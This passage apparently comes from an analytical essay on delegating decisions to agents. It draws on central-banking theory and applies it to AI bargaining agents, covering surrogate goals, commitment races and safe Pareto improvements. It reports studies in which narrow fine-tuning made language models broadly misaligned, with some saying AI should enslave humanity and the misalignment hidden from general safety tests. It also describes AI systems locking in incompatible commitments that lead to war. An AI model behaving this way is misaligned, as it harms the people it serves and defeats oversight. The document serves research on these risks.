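If there are any shocks, some value of w between 0 and 1 is always better than either 0 or 1. Near w = 0, a little concern for output adds only w² to the loss from inflation, while the gain from a better response to shocks is roughly proportional to w. This is why Rogoff found that the ideal banker gives inflation a large but finite extra weight. The best w depends on the size of the shocks, and would be about 0.53 if their variance were 4 instead of 1.

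Rogoff's banker, who has a distorted goal, therefore does better than the fixed rule without anyone having to list the shocks, but worse than the full rule. The gap is widest in a crisis. After a shock of −4, society's loss is 25 under the fixed rule, 18 with Rogoff's banker and 13 under the full rule.

However, a banker with distorted goals should not be allowed to choose a successor. In *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability*, Walsh (1995) points out that a conservative banker would gain by handing policy to someone more conservative, for the same reason that society gained by appointing the first one. With the figures above, society picks a banker with a weight of 0.31, who would pick one with about 0.13, who would pick one with about 0.06. Society's loss would rise back towards 2. An AI agent with a distorted objective would have the same incentive if it could set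 the goals of its own sub-agents.

### Walsh's penalty on inflation

*Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers* (Walsh, 1995) shows how to get the full rule's result without writing the rule. The banker keeps society's objective but pays a penalty proportional to inflation. With a penalty of 2π, the banker's condition becomes π + (π − πe + s − 1) + 1 = 0, which gives π = (πe − s)/2. Average inflation is then zero, so the banker chooses −s/2, and society's loss is 1.5.

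The contract does not mention the shock, so it works even if only the central bank can observe the shock. Anyone can look up the inflation rate, and the banker takes the shock into account when acting.

It is debatable whether this is a commitment or another distorted objective, because algebraically there is no difference. Society's loss plus 2π equals (π + 1)² + (x − 1)² minus a constant, which is the objective of a banker who sincerely wants inflation to be −1. *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* (Svensson, 1995) showed that a lowered inflation target can mimic Walsh's contract in this way and that it does better than Rogoff's banker. The bank could also aim for normal output instead of 1, which *Implementing Optimal Policy through Inflation Forecast Targeting* notes is enough to remove the average bias. A well-chosen distorted goal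 therefore also gets 1.5, so the choice is not simply between a crude distorted goal and a good commitment.

The contract's defenders distinguish the banker's goals from the penalty the banker has to pay. *Optimal Contracts and Inflation Targets Revisited* (Persson and Tabellini, 2024) assumes that the bank fully shares society's aims, and warns against confusing an inflation contract with the bank's general objectives. On this view, the penalty works like Schelling's bet on the house.

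Walsh stresses that a contract based on inflation alone works only if the banker shares society's view of the trade-off between inflation and output. A banker who cared only about inflation would respond to the same penalty by choosing inflation of −1 every time. Society's loss would then be 3, which is worse than with no contract. The penalty can therefore make a small correction to a faithful agent, but it can't replace faithfulness.

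A lower inflation target and a fixed penalty also have different effects when nobody knows exactly how much weight the banker gives inflation. Lowering the target changes the incentive in proportion to that weight, while the penalty is the same for every banker. *Incentive Schemes for Central Bankers under Uncertainty* found that the penalty then does better, because inflation varies considerably more under a lower target.

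A fine won't deter an AI agent that doesn't value money, and if its developer writes the penalty into its scoring, that distorts its objective. The principal could instead agree to pay a third party 2 for each unit of inflation and receive 2 for each unit of deflation. A faithful agent would take these payments into account, and since inflation averages zero, they would cost her nothing on average. This arrangement is a commitment because the agent still has the same goals as the principal.

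### When the contract cannot mention the circumstances

Walsh's penalty has to match the strength of the temptation. Suppose society's preferred output is either 0 or 2, with equal probability, instead of always 1. Everyone knows which it is before forming expectations, but nobody can prove it to a court. The right penalty is 0 when preferred output is 0 and 4 when it is 2, but the contract can't depend on something nobody can prove, so it has to set a penalty of 2 in both cases.

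| Arrangement | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Faithful banker, deciding afresh | 4.5 |
| Faithful banker with a penalty of 2π | 3.5 |
| Fixed rule of zero inflation | 3 |
| Rogoff's banker, with the best weight for this case (0.22) | 2.80 |
| Banker with a weight of 0.31 and a penalty of 0.62π | 2.73 |
| Banker who aims for normal output | 2.5 |
| Full rule | 2.5 |

The penalty alone now does worse than the rigid rule. Combining it with Rogoff's banker helps. Herrendorf and Lockwood's *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored* makes this point, showing that a banker with distorted priorities can be worth having even when the government can also use contracts and targets, if the bias varies and the government can't adjust its instructions to every circumstance.

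Persson and Tabellini reach a similar result with a different argument. They doubt that a contract can depend on the normal level of output, because economists need a model to measure it, and models differ. If it can't, the best contract adds a penalty for squared deviations from an inflation target. This penalty makes a faithful banker behave just like one who cares less about output, so the contract now contains the distortion. The penalty should be harsher if the temptation varies a lot and milder if there are large shocks to absorb.

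The banker who aims for normal output does as well as the full rule. This goal removes the temptation however strong it is, so no one has to measure the temptation's strength. But a government can't install a goal in a person, and if the normal level of output can't be verified, the government can't check afterwards which level the banker was aiming for.

Another option is to set a limit and leave the agent free within it. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) study a person who expects to be tempted to overspend, but also to learn something about how much she needs. A contract could specify the right spending for each case if outsiders could verify her needs. When only she knows them, the best plan always includes a minimum level of saving, and under certain conditions on how needs vary, it includes nothing else. This is because someone who claims the most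 extreme need would overspend whatever her true need was, so there is no benefit in giving her more freedom to spend.

For example, suppose her satisfaction is logarithmic in what she spends now and later, and her need to spend now is equally likely to be anywhere between half and one and a half times its average. If temptation makes her undervalue savings by a fifth, she should be required to save at least 44 per cent of her money. This minimum makes her save more than she otherwise would in half of all cases, and in the rest she decides for herself how much to save. Similarly, a principal could forbid her agent to accept less than a certain amount and let the agent decide about anything above it.

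Actual central banks have relied on short lists of exceptions. New Zealand's agreements with its central bank governor in the early 1990s defined price stability as inflation of 0 to 2 per cent. According to Walsh, they allowed deviations after changes in import and export prices, indirect taxes or government levies, and after natural disasters or a major loss of livestock to disease. These are all disturbances to supply, but the trouble in many countries later came from a fall in demand so deep that central banks could not cut interest rates any further.

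Persson and Tabellini show that this possibility creates the opposite credibility problem. In such a slump, higher expected inflation would benefit society by making borrowing cheaper in real terms. Depending on which problem is worse, the best contract may have to reward inflation instead of penalising it. They calculate that a one-in-four chance of such a slump would justify raising a 2 per cent inflation target to about 2.5 per cent.

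A distorted goal doesn't automatically work well after such a change either. Rogoff's banker would respond to a slump nobody had planned for, but the banker's dislike of inflation would now do harm. A distorted goal does little harm in unforeseen cases only if the distortion still pushes decisions in the right direction.

### McCallum's two objections

*Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, by the economist Bennett McCallum (1995), disputes the assumption that a central bank without a commitment device must produce an inflation bias. Average inflation is separate from the response to shocks, so a bank can decline to exploit people's expectations and still react to events. Nothing in the model physically prevents the bank from choosing −s/2 every time.

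The bank has a reason not to create surprise inflation. If people expect zero inflation, a surprise reduces society's current loss by 0.5, whatever the shock. But if people then expect inflation of 1 in the next period, that period's loss rises from 1.5 to 2.5. The bank should therefore hold back if it gives the next period more than half the weight of this one.

That reply depends on people noticing when the bank acts opportunistically. Inflation of 0.5 is the correct response to a shock of −1, but a bank trying to surprise people when there was no shock would also choose it. If only the bank can see the shock, people need a long record to tell restraint from opportunism. A bank that holds back even when nobody could catch it is relying on resolve, and so faces the difficulties that philosophers have found in resolve.

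McCallum's second objection is that a contract between a government and its central bank only moves the problem to the government. The government faces the same temptation as the bank, so it may in effect renegotiate the contract by not enforcing the penalty.

Walsh answers that institutions are usually harder to change than policies. A law may require a large majority to amend it, or require the government to publish any new instructions to the bank. Giordani and Spagnolo (2001) develop this reply by showing how political institutions can slow renegotiation, reduce the gains from it or prevent it. They consider the European Central Bank an example of credible delegation. McCallum is right that somebody must still be unable or unwilling to change the arrangement, but in the model the obstacle can be small. The government would gain 0.5 from a surprise, so any political loss above that is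 enough to protect Walsh's contract.

A moderate obstacle to overruling the central banker can even be better than an absolute one. Suppose the government incurs a penalty of 1 if it overrules Rogoff's banker. With no shock, overruling would gain it only about 0.24 before the penalty, so it leaves the banker alone. After a shock of −4, it would gain about 3.9, so it steps in. Walsh credits Susanne Lohmann (1992) with showing that such an override can improve the trade-off between inflation bias and a flexible response. The override provides for extreme events that nobody has described in advance, though people will expect somewhat more inflation if they foresee many overrides.

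### Agents that can follow long instructions

An agreement with a central banker has to be short enough for the public to judge whether the banker has kept it. An AI agent can apply hundreds of conditions, and its principal can use other models to search for cases she has missed. The fixed rule that performs worse than Rogoff's banker is therefore often the wrong comparison. The principal should compare a distorted goal with the most detailed rule that her rival will believe the agent follows, which may come close to a rule that covers every circumstance.

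Adding conditions to a commitment doesn't help when they depend on facts that outsiders can't confirm, such as the collapse of a market. Walsh's solution carries over where a public measure reflects what the agent did, as the inflation rate does, but a single private negotiation may not produce such a measure.

For unforeseen events, the principal can state a rule in terms of value, such as "refuse any package worth less than 1.5 to me". The agent would then accept the poor split if it came with free repairs but refuse it if it came with a free pen. This rule is as general as a goal, but unlike a distorted goal, it gives an agent that is faithful act by act a reason to misjudge value. Such an agent wants to accept a package worth 1, so it has a reason to persuade itself that the package is worth 1.5. The principal could have a separate model value the package, provided that model has no reason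 to favour a deal. An agent that is faithful to the plan would value the package honestly, but this would support the commitment only if the rival could be sure that the agent was faithful in this way.

A principal whose agent makes many deals can sometimes constrain the agent's average choice instead of describing circumstances. In the central banking model, the public responds only to the inflation it expects, so the commitment needs to fix only the average. A faithful banker who had to keep average inflation at zero over many years, but could choose freely each year, would settle on −s/2. Extra inflation this year would leave less room for inflation later, which has the same effect as Walsh's penalty. Persson and Tabellini recommend a practical version, in which a bank must keep inflation near its target on average over perhaps four years and explain any large deviation in a single year.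 A trading agent could have a similar budget for concessions, as long as its rivals could see the running total.

Commitment is easier in central banking than in bargaining for two reasons. First, nobody stages a drought or an oil shortage to trigger an exception, whereas a rival may fake whatever circumstances would let it make the poor offer, and a longer list gives it more exceptions to try. Second, legislatures and published laws slow changes to a central bank's mandate, whereas a principal can rewrite her agent's instructions in a minute. McCallum's second objection therefore applies more strongly to her, whether those instructions contain a detailed rule or a distorted goal.

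## Weighing the damage from distorted goals and from rival commitments

Suppose firm 1 from the quantity contest also sells in a second town, where it has no competitor. Demand and costs are the same there, so an honest agent would produce 1/4 and earn 1/16. If firm 1 has told its agent that a unit costs 3/8, the agent produces 5/16 and earns 15/256, which is 1/256 less. Firm 1 gains only 1/288 from the same lie in the contest, so it would have earned more over both towns by telling the truth.

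An agent uses the same objective in all its decisions, so distorting that objective to influence one rival affects every other decision where the distortion matters. The misinformed agent would also accept a customer's offer of 0.45 a unit and lose 0.05 on each unit. A faithful agent bound to produce 1/4 in the first town makes neither mistake, because its instruction covers only that town.

Firm 1 could limit the damage by giving its agent the false cost only for the first town, which is easy if the agent is a bidding program with a separate input for each market. A distortion that a developer has trained into a language model is harder to confine.

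### How far narrow training spreads

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Betley, Warncke and colleagues found in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026) that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in conversations unrelated to code, which they call emergent misalignment. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary, *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time after this training. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20 per cent of a chosen set of unrelated questions, up from 0 per cent, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humanity. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a misaligned answer rate of about 50 per cent for the more capable GPT-4.1.

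Financial examples, which are closer to a commercial agent's work, can have the same effect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. The researchers then adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more honest. This raised the honesty score above its original level, but over a fifth of the model's answers were still misaligned.

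None of these experiments trained a model to bargain hard. The apparent purpose of the training also seems to matter. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control experiment in which most of the broad misalignment disappeared when researchers presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. In the paper's own experiments, blocking internal patterns linked to the model's persona during fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. A developer who openly explained why an agent should refuse poor offers might therefore do less harm than one who trained it on false payoffs, but this is a guess, and both approaches would need to be tested.

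The effect may also be less stable than the headline figures imply. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it depends heavily on minor features of the training data. The apparent near-immediate cure from a few good examples was mostly due to differences in response length. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misalignment is broad but uneven across questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that existing safety measures can mix up faults the model already had, faults within the topic it was trained on, and new faults elsewhere.

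Uneven effects are hard to find by testing. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work by Dubiński and colleagues, who found that adding harmless data, or fine-tuning on it afterwards, hid the misalignment from general tests but not from prompts that resembled the original training. An agent trained for negotiation might pass a general safety test and misbehave in its next negotiation. *Knowingly Wrong* also cites a 2026 study by Jørgenvåg and colleagues in which training rewards with no harmful content had the same effect, so a developer can't assume that an innocent-looking distortion is safe. A deposit with an escrow company, or a filter that blocks one kind of acceptance, avoids this risk because it doesn't change the model's weights.

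### Surrogate goals

The closest direct test of giving a bargaining agent a new goal concerns threats. Suppose Alice tells Bob's agent that she will spend $100 on adverts attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. Bob could give his agent a surrogate goal, an idea Tobias Baumann proposed in 2017, by making it care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending $100 on the adverts. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost to her and with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing. A surrogate goal is meant to make a failed negotiation less harmful, not to win Bob better terms.

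Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to produce this behaviour in language models. GPT-4 drafted 101 scenarios, which the researchers filtered and corrected. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours unless a restaurant owner buys a listing in its directory. In the harmless version, the company instead threatens to burn the money that spreading the rumours would have cost.

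The simplest method was to explain surrogate goals in a prompt and instruct the model to adopt one. The researchers also fine-tuned the model to answer the harmless threat as it had answered the harmful one. They also tried a three-step procedure. The model first decides whether it faces a surrogate threat. If so, it translates the threat into the ordinary one it stands for, then answers the translation in a fresh conversation with no mention of surrogate goals. A variant used a model fine-tuned to translate.

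To measure accuracy, the researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario and compared how often the model gave in to the harmless threat with how often the original model gave in to the harmful one. Fine-tuning matched the two rates best, the three-step procedure was nearly as good, and the simple prompt was much worse. Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure also had no detectable effect on answers to ordinary threats.

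The researchers then tried 1,216 situations in which money might burn without anyone threatening to burn it, such as a bush fire approaching a house full of cash. An agent that saw preventing money from burning as an end in itself might waste its principal's resources on doing so.

| Method | Approximate change in behaviour where nobody made a threat |
|---|---|
| Three-step procedure | at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model |
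| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | a little over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | 9 points |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | over 10 points |

The fine-tuned models also received the simple prompt in this test, so training may not account for all 9 points. The three-step procedure did best because the model answers normally unless the first step detects a surrogate threat. The agent as a whole reacts to this harmless threat as though it had a new goal, but the model making the decision keeps its usual goals and receives only an ordinary threat. A developer can therefore give an agent a behaviour without the goal that would normally produce it.

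The procedure works partly by withholding information. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a model might be less inclined to give in if it knew the threat was harmless. An agent that is faithful in each individual act would have good reason to refuse, since its principal loses nothing if Alice burns her money. The arrangement must therefore bind the agent to act on the translation, and Alice will switch to the harmless threat only if she can verify that the agent is bound.

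Fine-tuning had little or no effect on tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and truthfulness, or on which statements about values and attitudes the models agreed with. Nothing like emergent misalignment appeared. This is some evidence that narrow training for bargaining can leave a model's other behavior largely unchanged, but the models were old. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024 and tested the other methods on models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. GPT-3.5 refused so many translation requests that its three-step results covered only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

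The models could also only give in or refuse, so their answer to the translated threat applied directly to the original one. If Bob's agent could respond to hostile adverts by running its own, it would be unclear what the matching response to burning money is. No rival took part, so the study doesn't show whether a real one would make the harmless threat.

### When both sides commit

Binding an agent leaves its goals intact, but a rival can bind its agent too. In the quantity contest, if both firms bind their agents to 1/4, each firm earns nothing. The table shows firm 1's profit, then firm 2's, when each firm either binds its agent to 1/4 or leaves it free to respond to what the other firm has done.

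| | Firm 2 bound | Firm 2 free |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 bound | 0, 0 | 1/32, 1/64 |
| Firm 1 free | 1/64, 1/32 | 1/36, 1/36 |

If firm 1 does not know whether firm 2 is bound, it should bind its agent only if it thinks the chance that firm 2 is bound is below 2/11, or about 18 per cent. If both firms bind with exactly that probability, neither can do better by changing its plan. Both are then bound at once about 3 per cent of the time, and each earns 9/352 on average, 8 per cent less than if neither could bind.

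Distorted goals are less dangerous than fixed quantities in this contest. Two misinformed agents still adjust to each other, so each firm earned 1/50 when both reported a cost of 2/5. But distorted goals can be as rigid as fixed quantities. In the two-offer bargain, if the rival also sends an agent with distorted goals, one that prefers no deal to making the good offer, the two agents never agree and both sides get 0.

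The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation concerned with conflict between AI systems, gives a similar example in its April 2026 research agenda. Two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource. Because verification takes time, both do this before either learns of the other's commitment. Each could have made its demand lapse if the two demands were incompatible, but a rival that knew this could exploit it by demanding more.

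### Commitment races

If the first side to commit gets the better deal, each wants to commit before the other. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that this can push agents into commitments they haven't thought through. In a game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, but both may do it at once. Who counts as first depends on what each agent knows, not necessarily on clock time. An agent that learns of its rival's commitment before making its own will adapt to it, so an agent may prefer not to learn too much about its rival too soon.

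Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve, early on, to punish anyone who bullies them. Each uses a formula for dividing gains to decide which demands count as bullying, but one uses the Nash bargaining solution and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, the small difference between the formulas commits them to war.

One objection is that intelligent agents would see this coming and make better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure is to commit early, while still ignorant, so agents might not yet be wise enough. Another objection is that people seldom carry out ruinous threats. The reply is that software can bind itself by changing its code and may have less of a reputation to protect. Kokotajlo was not certain that the problem was serious, and there is still no agreed answer. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily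 solve*, a post from April 2025, first argued that an agent could escape the race by not simulating its rival until it had committed, but its author reported a potentially fatal flaw within days. The remaining proposal is a way to stop a small overlap between two demands from growing into a disaster.

Principals can't avoid the commitment race by giving their agents distorted goals instead of binding orders. The Center on Long-Term Risk counts changes to an agent's values or decision theory as commitments, and Kokotajlo describes adopting an updateless theory as making many commitments at once. A principal who visibly retrains her agent to dislike poor splits has entered the race just as much as if she had removed its ability to accept them.

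### Safe Pareto improvements

Another response is to leave both sides' demands as they are and make a clash less damaging. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) defines a safe Pareto improvement as a change to the game that is certain to leave every principal at least as well off, however the agents would have played. The principals don't have to agree on what is fair or predict who would have won.

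In their example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, want the same desert and let commissions decide how to pursue it. Each commission may send an army or only a political leader, and may claim the desert or hold back. A country with an army can invade one without, so by default both send armies. If both then claim the desert, they fight a devastating war. The countries instead tell their commissions to send only leaders, but to score a clash between leaders as if it were a war. Each country's instruction applies only if the other country gives the same one. The table lists Aliceland's payoff first.

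| Who claims the desert | True payoffs with armies | Commissions' scores without armies | True payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions' scores match the payoffs in the original dispute, so they should make the same claims as before, but a clash now gives each country 1 instead of −3. In the symmetric equilibrium, each commission claims the desert a quarter of the time, so both claim it one time in 16, and each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. Even without knowing these odds, the countries can see that neither will end up worse off than before.

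The false score for a clash is essential. With true scores and no armies, each commission would do better to claim the desert whatever the other did, so both would claim it and each country would get 1. Aliceland would reject that arrangement if it expected to get 2 from the original dispute because Bobbesia would back down. With the false score, Aliceland keeps whatever bargaining advantage it had.

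This example therefore needs changed goals as well as a joint commitment. Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe a game in which only one player has to change her agent's goals. Their later paper *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies the same reasoning to someone who chooses which of several games other people will play. That person can sometimes tell, without changing anybody's goals, that one game is better for everyone.

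### Promises that leave goals unchanged

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* shows how players can get a similar benefit while keeping their own goals. In its example, two countries dispute a newly navigable seaway, and each can send its navy or merely announce a claim. They agree to write their choices on paper first and reveal them at the same time. These written choices form a token game. They have no effect in themselves, but the countries have promised to carry out a particular plan for each pair of choices.

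| Written choices | Payoffs without the promise | Payoffs with the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| First sends its navy, second announces | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both send their navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Every payoff v becomes 0.6v + 2, so the countries face the same trade-offs as before and should make the same choices. The countries produce the new payoffs by using public lotteries to choose what they actually do. For the pair (5, 2), they use actions that neither would choose by default, which give one country 8 and the other −1. The first country gets the 8 with probability 2/3, and the second with probability 1/3. For the last pair, they toss a coin to decide whether to fight or announce joint claims. (The paper prints −5.5 for this pair, which doesn't fit its own formula.)

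Others can check whether the countries kept these promises by watching what they do, without examining anyone's goals. The disadvantage is that a clash must still harm the countries. They play for their true payoffs, so if they made clashes harmless, both would have more reason to send their navies. In the desert example, a clash lowered only the commissions' scores.

Players can avoid this damage without changing goals if they can prove what they would have done by default. They can then promise to replace each bad default outcome with a better one. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* proves that such a promise can provide a safe Pareto improvement whenever an inefficient outcome remains after the players rule out actions that are always worse than some alternative. The three-step procedure for surrogate threats has the same structure, since it works out how the agent would have answered the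 ordinary threat and then gives that answer.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, extend the idea to programs that read each other's code. In their example, two assistants are arranging a meeting. Slot 1 gives their principals 3 and 1, slot 2 gives them 1 and 3, and slot 3 gives them 1 each. If the assistants insist on different slots, the meeting doesn't happen and both principals get 0. Each program can contain a fallback that moves the meeting to slot 3 if the two defaults clash and the other program proposes the same change. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this renegotiation, although both programs contain the fallback from the start. Neither principal's goals change.

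They prove that each player will want a program of this kind if she is certain that others won't punish her for using one. Under similar assumptions, she will accept fallbacks that give her at least her lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes, which is 1 in the example.

A fallback can still encourage tougher demands. Suppose a rival insists on slot 2. Without a fallback, a principal gets 0 if her assistant insists on slot 1 and 1 if it concedes. With the fallback, she gets 1 either way, so her assistant may as well insist. If both assistants reason like this, they always end up in slot 3, where the total payoff is 2 instead of 4. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks, and expects agents to take part only if doing so won't lead their counterparts to demand more. It is unclear how to test for this effect, because an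 agent might demand 60 per cent whether or not its counterpart takes part, but would have demanded only 50 per cent if it had known beforehand that its counterpart would not take part.

### How often these arrangements apply

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, searched 350,000 random two-player games for safe Pareto improvements. Each player had three to nine actions, and payoffs were random numbers between 0 and 1.

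| Arrangement | Players' or agents' goals | Games with an improvement | Games where it can help both players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on a single outcome | unchanged | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Give agents new goals | changed | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Give agents new goals and allow payments | changed | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| Token game | unchanged | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| Token game in which players can destroy their own gains | unchanged | 10.6% | 8.0% |
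| Token game with payments | unchanged | 46.3% | 13.3% |

Token games with payments apply far more often than any other arrangement, but 71 per cent of the improvements they offer help only one player and leave the other as well off as before. If an improvement has to help both players, token games with payments apply only slightly more often than new goals with payments. Real disputes don't have random payoffs, so these figures are better for comparing the arrangements than for predicting how often a negotiator could use one.

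Sauerberg and Oesterheld also propose selling a contract to an outsider, which works in nearly any game where the players' total payoff can vary. In one version of Chicken, the players lose 9 each if neither swerves and otherwise get 6 in total. They promise that if neither swerves in a token game, they will play one of the better outcomes in the real game and pay the outsider the 24 this saves. If each refuses to swerve one time in six, the contract is worth 2/3. Selling it at that price raises the players' expected total from 5⅓ to 6. Their goals stay the same, but the method requires that they cannot make promises before the sale that raise the contract's price, and that the outsider cannot influence their play.

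Players may still disagree about which improvement to use. With new goals and no payments, both players preferred the same improvement in nearly every game that had one, and they had a real conflict in only 0.2 per cent of all games. With token games and payments, they had a real conflict in 8.4 per cent of all games, because payments also give them more ways to divide the gains.
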